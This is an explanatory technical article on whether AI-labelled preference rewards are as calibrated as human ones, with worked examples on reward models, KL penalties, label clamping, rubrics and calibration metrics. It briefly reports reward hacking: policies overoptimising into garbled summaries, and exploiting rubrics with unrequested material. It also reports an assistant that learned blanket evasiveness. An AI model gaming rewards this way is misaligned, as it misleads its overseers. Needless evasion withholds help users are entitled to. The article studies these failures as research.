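# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: are AI-labelled rewards as calibrated as human-labelled ones?

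## Human feedback, AI feedback and reward models

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on another AI model's judgements of its answers. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid people make those judgements. Developers use both methods to train for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule or check with a program, such as whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful.

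RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert describes RLAIF as now a default method for training on preferences. How well AI judgements can replace human ones depends on how training uses them, which is easiest to see in RLHF.

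### RLHF in three steps

*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an OpenAI paper on an early use of the method, includes a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics. He writes that he is athletic and likes doing flips off bridges and on his snowboard, asks whether it is too late to start, and mentions at the end that he lives in San Jose, California. The model has to summarise the post. Summary A says that he wants to do gymnastics at 28 and asks whether it is too late. Summary B asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA", which wrongly implies that the city is the obstacle.

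**Imitation.** Developers first train the model to reproduce answers that people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind OpenAI's account, used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For a general assistant, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used hired labellers' example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the supervised baseline. Given the gymnastics post, it might write A or B. Imitation does little to steer it towards A, because the training objective does not distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms.

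**The reward model.** Next, a labeller reads the post with both summaries and picks the better one, say A. The record of that choice is a preference label. Picking is usually easier than writing an ideal answer, and it goes quickly: Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The labels train a reward model, typically a copy of the supervised baseline with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score r, in place of a next word. The Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction:

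P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and r(A) − r(B) is the margin. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1 and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

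Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

At a margin of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 for a label choosing A and 1.31 for a label choosing B. If every labeller chose A, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. But people disagree, and if 73 labellers in 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1, where the predicted probability equals the share who chose A. Increasing the margin further raises the total loss on the 27 labels for B by more than it lowers the total loss on the 73 for A. The margin therefore reflects how divided people are as well as which answer most of them prefer, so another kind of labeller could get the winner right and the margin badly wrong.

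**Reinforcement learning.** The supervised baseline becomes the policy, the model being trained. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring summaries like A more likely and low-scoring ones like B less likely. This stage uses no human labels; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and the policy can produce text unlike the examples in that set. When OpenAI optimised the policy too far, its summary of the gymnastics post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the top one per cent of the human-written ones. Optimising for more reward eventually made the summaries worse, which is called overoptimisation.

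Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the supervised baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

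Suppose β = 0.5 and, with invented scores, summary A scores 1.5. If the policy has become twice as likely as the baseline to write A, the penalty is 0.35, which leaves 1.15. The garbled summary scores 4, but the policy has become 22,000 times as likely as the baseline to write it. The penalty is therefore 5, which leaves −1, so the garbled summary is no longer worth writing. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

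The penalty also determines how far a given difference in reward moves the policy from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4, so the size of the margin matters as well as its sign. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same relation to train the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

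### The step that RLAIF changes

RLAIF keeps the imitation stage and the reinforcement learning unchanged, but a language model, the critic, compares A with B instead of a person. The critic reads the post and both summaries and returns either a plain choice (a hard label) or a probability, such as 0.8 for A (a soft label). The reward model then learns from these labels as it would from people's. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the human preference probability with an AI's. Some later versions drop the reward model and take the reward directly from the critic.

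Here "critic" always means a language model that judges answers. The word has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods such as PPO, the critic is the value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will receive from the current point in its answer. These predictions make the training updates less noisy. The value function does not compare or label answers. The two meanings are especially easy to confuse because Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started their value function from a copy of the reward model.

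*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, introduced the term RLAIF. An AI model chose the better of two replies to a harmful prompt according to a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". These AI labels replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, so the first reward model of this kind was trained on both. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. However, the new assistant had also gone through a round of criticising and rewriting its own answers before reinforcement learning began, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

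In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study first circulated in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noted that the question was still open and made the first direct comparison. They trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels for the same tasks, then asked people which policy's outputs they preferred.

### Why developers wanted to replace human labellers

According to Bai and colleagues, RLHF usually needs at least tens of thousands of labels, and the summarisation project alone collected 64,832 comparisons. Labels are expensive, and getting good ones takes work. In an earlier project, OpenAI found that labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models reflected those ratings. For the next project, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, built an onboarding process, answered questions in a shared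 chat room and held one-on-one video calls.

Much of that effort has to be repeated. Developers need new labels when they change the definition of a good answer or want to compare the policy's latest answers, which may differ greatly from those in the original data. With an AI critic, they can change the objective by rewriting the instructions and running the labelling again. Bai and colleagues name shorter iteration time as one of their motives for using AI feedback.

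They also criticised the human labels. Their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the earlier assistant had learned to be evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. No one could inspect tens of thousands of labels and work out their overall objective, whereas anyone can read a list of about ten principles.

Some of the labelling is unpleasant. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers had to bait a model into producing harmful text and then compare the results. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers marked whether answers contained sexual or violent content, encouraged abuse or self-harm, or denigrated a protected group. An AI critic can compare the results instead, although Bai and colleagues do not list sparing people from harmful text among their motives. Their method still involved some exposure, because many of the harmful prompts came from crowdworkers'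 earlier attempts to provoke the model.

The remaining motive is to prepare for tasks that people can't easily judge. OpenAI wanted to train models on questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to verify, and noted that gathering enough human evaluations would take a long time. Bai and colleagues expected AI systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks, and wanted methods of supervision that would still work then. They said the supervising model would have to improve along with the model it supervises and stay faithful to the intended goals. This motive is in tension with the others, because where people can no longer judge the answers, their labels are no longer a good standard for checking the critic.

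### Agreement, calibration and usefulness in training

Whether AI labels are as good as human ones depends on agreement with people, calibration and usefulness. The critic agrees with people if it picks the answers they pick. It is calibrated if, for example, people prefer an answer 80% of the time when the critic gives it a probability of 0.8. Its judgements are useful if training on them produces a model that people prefer.

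Agreement with human labels is not a fixed standard, because labellers also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a critic that matches a single human label three times in four may be doing as well as another person would. The standard also depends on who does the labelling. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's plain-language account of the same project, states that the procedure fits models to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, with no guarantee that it fits those of any broader group.

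A critic can agree with people often and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose 73% of people choose A on each of many pairs like the two gymnastics summaries, and a critic always gives A a probability of 0.99. No critic could agree with people more often on these pairs. Yet a reward model that fits the critic's labels will learn a margin of 4.6, while one that fits human labels would learn a margin of 1. With β = 0.5, the trained policy then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 9,800 instead of 7.4, and loses variety that people would have been content with.

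A critic can be well calibrated and still produce useless labels. If the order of the answers in each pair is random, people will choose the first one half the time, so a critic that always gives the first answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred is perfectly calibrated. But it agrees with people no more often than chance, and a reward model can learn nothing about their preferences from its labels.

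Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result. On summaries, their AI-labelled reward model matched human choices 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the human-labelled one, yet people preferred the two resulting policies equally often. The human-labelled model had an advantage in the accuracy test because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. Higher accuracy also didn't mean a better policy when two AI-labelled reward models were compared. The one that matched human choices 77.9% of the time produced a worse policy than the one that matched them 74.2% of the time.

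Part of the explanation is that agreement and calibration are averages over a fixed set of answers, while training pushes a policy toward whichever answers score best. Liu and colleagues show how a reward model with a small average error can still lead a policy to answers where the model's error is large. The kind of error matters too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent preference for, say, longer answers does not, so training keeps rewarding it.

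Successful training does not prove that the labels are calibrated either. If a critic's labels double every margin, a developer who also doubles the penalty weight β gets the same policy. An overconfident critic can therefore produce a model that people like if its overconfidence is uniform and the developer tunes β to match. If the critic is overconfident about only some kinds of answer, no single value of β will correct it.

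## How an AI critic's judgement is turned into a reward

How developers turn a critic's output into a reward determines how much of its uncertainty reaches the policy. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so developers can read the probability of each short answer a critic might give. Some methods use these probabilities in the reward. Others keep only the most likely answer, so a close call produces the same reward as an obvious one.

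### Labels distilled into a reward model

Lee and colleagues give the critic a prompt that starts with a preamble explaining the task, sometimes in as much detail as the instructions for human labellers. A few optional worked examples follow, then the post with its two summaries, and finally the text "Preferred Response=". The critic's next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers take the log-probabilities of these two tokens and apply a softmax, which exponentiates both and divides each result by the sum of the two results.

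Suppose summary A of the gymnastics post comes first, and the critic gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.08. The other 0.20 goes to irrelevant tokens. Dividing each of the two probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives a soft label of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a similar formula for yes-or-no verdicts, but first adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. Sampling a verdict from this distribution gives only a yes or no and discards the probabilities. Developers can't always get all the probabilities they need, because some commercial services reveal the log-probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, and others return only text. In that case, developers can ask the critic to write down its probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes one prompt for a single number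 between 0 and 1, and another for a choice with a confidence from 1 to 5. The number the critic writes may not match its probability of choosing A.

The order of the summaries also affects the critic's choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest of their three PaLM 2 critics chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did in 56%. In these cases the largest nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the one shown second. The researchers therefore query the critic once in each order and average the results. If a summary gets 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, its label is 0.7.

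Averaging the probabilities from the two answer orders also makes labels a little less confident. Suppose that coming first adds a fixed amount to an answer's margin, measured in log-odds, and that an answer gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. These correspond to margins of 2.2 and 0, so the margin without the position effect is their average, 1.1, or a probability of 0.75. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.7, which is closer to even.

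The result also depends on whether developers average the critic's probabilities before taking a verdict or take a verdict from each and then average. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines this choice. If the critic gives response A a 0.9 probability of being better when the two responses appear in one order and 0.45 when they are swapped, the two verdicts cancel out. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.675, which still favours A.

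Averaging a critic's judgements over both orders of the answers removes position bias but leaves other biases in place. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 critics on eight sets of human-labelled comparisons and found that averaging raised mean agreement with the human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. But it lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6% on one set, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. On that set, position bias had partly masked the critics' preference for longer answers.

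The reward model then learns from the soft labels. For a label p in favour of A and a margin m = r(A) − r(B), the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(m))

The training loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, where m is the reward margin between two responses and p is the critic's probability that the first is better. Solving for the margin gives m = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a label of 0.7 sets a target margin of about 0.85. If the critic's probability is right, that one soft label contains as much information about the margin as many human choices split 70 to 30.

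When a reward model is trained on hard labels, only disagreement between labels limits the reward margin it learns between two responses. An AI critic that always picks its most likely verdict labels a given pair the same way every time, so much of this disagreement is missing. Hard AI labels can therefore lead to larger margins than hard human labels would.

Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They used the largest PaLM 2 model to label the pairs and trained a much smaller one as the reward model. A probability can be read from either the critic's label or the reward model's margin. The two can differ because the reward model has to fit all the labels at once and may not reproduce any particular one.

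### Constitutional AI: soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues also normalise two log-probabilities, but their prompt includes a principle. The prompt contains a conversation, one principle, two replies marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and sampled one at random for each comparison. Mixing principles seemed to give a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout. Both replies came from the model that would become the policy, so at the start of reinforcement learning the reward model would be scoring replies similar to those it was trained on.

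"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a reward model trained on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness. Because the model gives each answer a single score, how strongly the AI labels favour one answer over another affects the balance between the two goals. If the labels favour it too strongly, harmlessness gets more weight relative to helpfulness than the developers intended.

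Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the critic's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

The researchers also had the critic reason in writing before answering, using an assistant they had already trained to be helpful and adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt. This pushed the probabilities used as labels close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually stated which reply was better. These probabilities mostly reflect whether the verdict will match the reasoning just written. They give little information about how often another attempt at the reasoning would have reached the opposite conclusion.

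Wang and colleagues measured the same narrowing in GPT-4o. When it compared pairs of answers from the RewardBench test set on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it.

Bai and colleagues responded by clamping the probabilities, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. A range of 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses. The effect on the target margin is large:

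| Label for A | Target margin | Effect on the odds of A over B when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | multiplied by 2.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | multiplied by 16 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | multiplied by about 9,800 |

With the narrower range, a label's target margin can't exceed ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The cap applies to each comparison separately. If A beats B by this maximum and B beats C by the same amount, A's score is about 0.81 above C's, so a policy can still gain a lot of reward through a series of small improvements.

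Clamping labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 does not recover the lost information, because 0.65 and 0.999 both become 0.6. If nearly all the original labels are close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped ones are 0.4 or 0.6. These are hard labels with a small fixed margin, which would match human judgement if people split 60 to 40 on every question. The evidence for clamping is also thin, because Bai and colleagues compared label types by the apparent quality of the trained models' responses and gave no measurements.

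Sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging the verdicts would recover some of the information. If seven attempts in ten end in A, the label is about 0.7. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five attempts made the critic slightly more accurate on a set of test questions, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced agreement with people. Lee and colleagues' default prompt for summaries also had the critic reason first, but only once for each order of the two summaries. If its verdicts were as one-sided as those of Bai and colleagues' critic, most of the averaged labels would have been close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

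### Scoring answers directly during training

In both of these methods, the reward model is trained on an early policy's answers and becomes less accurate as training changes the policy. Periodically retraining it on new labels is slow. In Lee and colleagues' alternative, direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), the critic scores each answer during training. The critic was not trained on the early policy's answers, so the policy cannot drift away from the critic's training data in the same way, but the critic may still misjudge unusual answers.

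The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 is awful and 10 is perfect. The researchers take the probability of each possible score, normalise the ten probabilities so that they sum to one, and calculate the weighted mean:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Suppose the critic gives summary A a 0.2 probability of scoring 6, 0.5 of scoring 7 and 0.3 of scoring 8. The mean score is 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale the mean to between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into 0.36.

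Averaging a critic's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, preserves differences between answers that are lost when only the most likely score is used. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods for several kinds of judgement, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When critics scored RewardBench answers one at a time without written reasoning, using the most likely score produced ties in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

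Direct scoring requires calling the critic for every answer the policy produces in training. Lee and colleagues used their smallest PaLM 2 model as the critic to save computation. A large critic is more practical when it only has to label a fixed set of pairs once.

The ten probabilities show how uncertain the critic is about the score, but taking the mean discards that information. A certain 7 and an even split between 4 and 10 give the same reward. The difference between two rewards also doesn't correspond to any particular share of people preferring one answer to the other. One point on the ten-point scale becomes 0.22 after rescaling, and the greatest possible difference is 2. If that difference were treated as a Bradley-Terry margin, it would imply that only 88% of people prefer a perfect answer to an awful one.

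A preference probability can still be calculated from the full distributions of the two scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model this way, treating the probability that A's score is higher than B's as the probability that people prefer A. Suppose A has a 0.2 probability of scoring 6, 0.5 of scoring 7 and 0.3 of scoring 8, while B has a 0.2 probability of scoring 5, 0.5 of scoring 6 and 0.3 of scoring 7. If the two scores are independent, A's is higher with probability 0.69, B's is higher with probability 0.06, and they tie with probability 0.25. The method counts only outright wins, so the two preference probabilities add up to 0.75. Splitting the ties equally would give A about 0.82. The same calculation works for a critic that has not been trained this way, but its uncertainty about a score may not match how much people disagree.

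Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, make the probability itself the reward. Their critic reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. They average over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then recalibrate with a two-parameter Platt fit:

reward = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

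They fitted a and b once, on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, and kept them fixed during training. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, an overconfident probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Of eight earlier methods that used a critic's probabilities as rewards, they count only two as calibrated. Their task has a definite right answer, whereas recalibrating a critic of summaries in the same way would require human preference labels.

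Even a calibrated reward can lose its scale in the training algorithm. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The usual version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two answers, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.99 and 0.01. Agnihotri and Kapoor leave out the division so that the size of the difference still affects training.

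### Critics that write a critique first

Many newer critics are generative reward models, which judge by producing text or token probabilities instead of a score from an added output layer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, divides them into probability-based models, which use the probability of a verdict, and critique-based models, which write their feedback in words. *IRPM* (2026) describes a critique-based model that reads one answer y to a prompt x, writes a critique c and then gives a score s:

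P(c, s | x, y) = P(c | x, y) · P(s | x, y, c)

The probability of a score is an average over all the critiques the model might have written, but a single run gives only the score's probability given one critique. Likewise, if a critic compares two answers and 70% of its critiques lead to a near-certain A and 30% to a near-certain B, one run gives A a probability close to 1 or 0, not 0.7. Developers can estimate the 0.7 by sampling many critiques, but the model has to write each one.

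The critic's own training can also make it overconfident. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of critic to compare stories. "Answer-Only" critics learned to imitate the correct verdict. "Thinking" critics wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a basic reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

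Suppose 73% of the labels on some type of pair favour A. Imitation training minimises its loss when the critic gives A a probability of 0.73. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the critic for correct verdicts. A critic that chooses A 73% of the time is correct in about 61% of cases, while one that always chooses A is correct in 73%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the critic towards certainty, even where the labels are divided.

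Raychev and colleagues trained their policies only on hard preferences, whichever kind of critic they used. The policy wrote two stories, the critic judged them in both orders, and the training program added up the verdicts. If the verdicts cancelled out, the program discarded the pair. Otherwise it trained the policy on the winner and loser by direct preference optimisation. This filter removes some of the closest pairs, but among the rest, a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. An Answer-Only critic's verdict still has a usable probability, but this procedure discards it.

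A tie option helps only if the critic uses it when it should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied the equivalent problem in fact-checking, using claims whose benchmark label was "conflicting". The prompt described that verdict in detail and gave three examples of it, but four recent models still answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21% to 48% of cases.

### Rubric checklists

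A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer. In one version, a critic marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

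Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls to avoid have a weight of 0.9.

A rubric for the gymnastics post might have two essential criteria, that the summary mentions the man's wish to start gymnastics at 28 and that it includes his question about whether that is too late. A pitfall criterion could require that the summary not present San Jose as an obstacle, and an optional one could cover his athletic background. Summary A meets all but the optional criterion and scores 2.9 out of 3.2, or 0.91. Summary B misses the optional criterion too and presents San Jose as an obstacle, so it scores 0.63.

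A third summary that mentions his athletic background but leaves out his question would get 0.69, more than B. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a way for policies to exploit rubrics. A policy can get the main decision wrong and make up the points with unrequested material. One remedy is to group criteria and award points for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it.

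Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that answers can meet different criteria and still get the same total score. They borrow a model from educational testing, where it is used to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its standard two-parameter form, each question has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. They apply the model to rubrics to estimate an answer's quality from the pattern of verdicts on the criteria.

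Other versions use finer judgements. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives half marks for partly meeting a criterion. It combines the rubric score with a separate overall rating out of ten and the results of programs that check requirements such as length. Gunjal and colleagues also tested having the critic read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which avoids fixed weights.

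A developer could read the probability of "yes" for each criterion in the same way as the probability of "1" in a comparison. Rounding it to met or not met makes 0.55 and 0.95 count the same. Gunjal and colleagues note that their formula would also work with continuous values. But even if every "yes" probability were calibrated, the total would still be a share of points. Summary A's score of 0.91 does not mean that 91% of people would prefer it to another summary, and we can't work out from its 0.28 lead over B what share of people would prefer A.

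### Tournaments

When a critic scores each answer separately, the scores become less informative as the policy improves, because its answers to a prompt grow more alike. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scores bunching in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In an example from its training, repeated scores of the same answer varied about as much as scores of different answers. Dividing by the small standard deviation of the group's scores then amplifies this noise.

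The critic reads two answers at a time and scores each one, then does the same with the order reversed. The answer with the higher total score wins. In a round-robin tournament, every answer is compared with every other, and its result is the share of comparisons it wins. Eight answers need 28 comparisons, each in both orders. A version that needs fewer comparisons first compares seven of the answers with the eighth, a reference answer that the policy generates by always choosing its most likely next token. These results set the seeding for a knockout tournament, which needs another seven comparisons.

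*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats its tournaments with the answers reshuffled, gives points to the winners, and rescales the totals so that the best answer to each prompt gets about 1 and the worst gets 0. The best of eight poor answers therefore gets the same tournament reward as the best of eight excellent ones. Because these rewards are relative, the paper does not use them to judge whether training has converged.

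Counting wins also loses the strength of each preference. Suppose a critic gives answer A a 0.55 probability of beating B and of beating C, and gives B a 0.55 probability of beating C. Counting the likelier answer as the winner gives A, B and C win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, which reflects how close the critic judged the answers to be. But if GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the two sets of rewards become identical.

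## Theory: what it means for a reward to be calibrated against human labels

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single reward score is not a probability, because only the differences between scores are meaningful. Calibration is therefore a property of the predicted probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), or of a probability that a critic outputs directly.

Write q for the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A, and Y for the person's label, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The prediction is calibrated if, for every value of q that occurs,

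P(Y = 1 | q) = q

A critic that is calibrated under this definition can become miscalibrated if the test uses different comparisons or if Y comes from different labellers.

### ECE, the Brier score and recalibration

Suppose a critic picks one of two answers as better in each of 200 comparisons. It gives its pick a probability of 0.9 in 100 comparisons and 0.6 in the other 100. People agree with 78 of the picks at 0.9 and 60 of the picks at 0.6.

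Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (share of comparisons in the group) · |mean probability − share of people agreeing|

The gap is 0.12 for the picks at 0.9 and zero for the picks at 0.6, so the ECE is 0.06.

The Brier score is the mean of (q − Y)² over all comparisons. When q is 0.9, each agreement adds 0.01 and each disagreement adds 0.81, for an average of 0.186. When q is 0.6, the average is 0.24, so the overall score is 0.213.

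Replacing both probabilities with 0.69, the critic's overall agreement rate, puts all 200 predictions in one group. The stated probability then matches the observed frequency, so the ECE drops to zero. But the probabilities no longer distinguish the critic's safer picks from its doubtful ones, and the Brier score rises slightly, to 0.214. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models that score steps in a solution, warns that measures based on groups can give good scores to this kind of collapse.

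Recalibration keeps the distinction and corrects the overconfidence. A Platt fit with a = 0.48 and b = 0.21 changes 0.9 to 0.78 and leaves 0.6 where it was:

| Critic | Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Target margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.213 | 2.20 and 0.41 |
| Constant | 0.69 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.80 |
| Recalibrated | 0.78 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.206 | 1.27 and 0.41 |

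Separating the two groups improves the original critic's Brier score by 0.0081, but overstating its confidence in the 0.9 picks worsens it by 0.0072, so it scores only slightly better than the constant critic. Even the recalibrated critic can't get below 0.206 on these groups, because people disagree. A critic with a Brier score of 0.20 on one data set may therefore be worse than a critic with 0.23 on another where opinions are more divided.

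All three versions pick the same answers and agree with people 69% of the time. Park and colleagues note that ranking answers, for instance to choose the best of several, doesn't require calibration, because any transformation that preserves the order gives the same result. But reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the margin. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, a label of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 81, compared with about 13 for a label of 0.78.

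### One label, a majority or a share

The calculation so far treats each human label as the truth, but a label is one person's choice. Suppose 73% of a population prefer summary A to summary B. The best prediction of a randomly chosen person's label is 0.73, while the best prediction of the majority's choice is 1. The best prediction of a small panel's majority vote lies in between, at 0.82 for three labellers and 0.87 for five. With the population's preferences unchanged, the target margin therefore rises from 1.0 for single labels to 1.5 for panels of three and 1.9 for panels of five.

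A critic that predicts the true share of people who prefer a response will therefore look underconfident on a test set of majority votes. Recalibrating it on those votes would make differences in reward too large for a developer who wants the policy to reflect how divided people are.

Predicting the share of labellers who prefer a response is also harder than being calibrated against individual labels. A critic might give 0.7 both to pairs that split labellers 60–40 and to pairs that split them 80–20. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the critic is calibrated even though it gets the share wrong for every pair. With one label per pair, a developer can detect the error only by knowing how to separate the two kinds.

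Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, make the share the explicit target. They replace the single reward with an ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight. Let p* be the share of labellers who prefer A and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

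over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model. For the two summaries, one function with weight 0.73 could favour A and another with weight 0.27 could favour B.

The researchers report that their ensembles had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function. The comparison uses only which answer a function scores higher, so a single function always predicts 0 or 1. If 73% of labellers prefer one answer, its squared error is at least 0.073. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single reward function that scored that answer 1 point higher would predict about 73%.

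Ensembles have a clearer advantage when preferences do not fit on one scale. If three equal groups of people rank three summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Matching these shares would require a score margin of 0.69 for each pair, but if each summary has a single score, the margins must sum to zero around the cycle. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair, whereas an ensemble with one function per group predicts the correct share for every pair. A critic could give correct probabilities for all three comparisons, and a reward model trained on them could still be miscalibrated.

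The proposal also changes how the minority is represented. If a policy starts out writing A and B equally often and is trained on a calibrated margin of 1 with β = 0.5, it ends up writing A 88% of the time, although only 73% of people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues instead train a separate policy on each reward function. A developer can then draw a policy at random in proportion to its weight, so that the minority's policy answers 27% of requests, or show users several answers, or pick the policy that fits a user's stated preferences.

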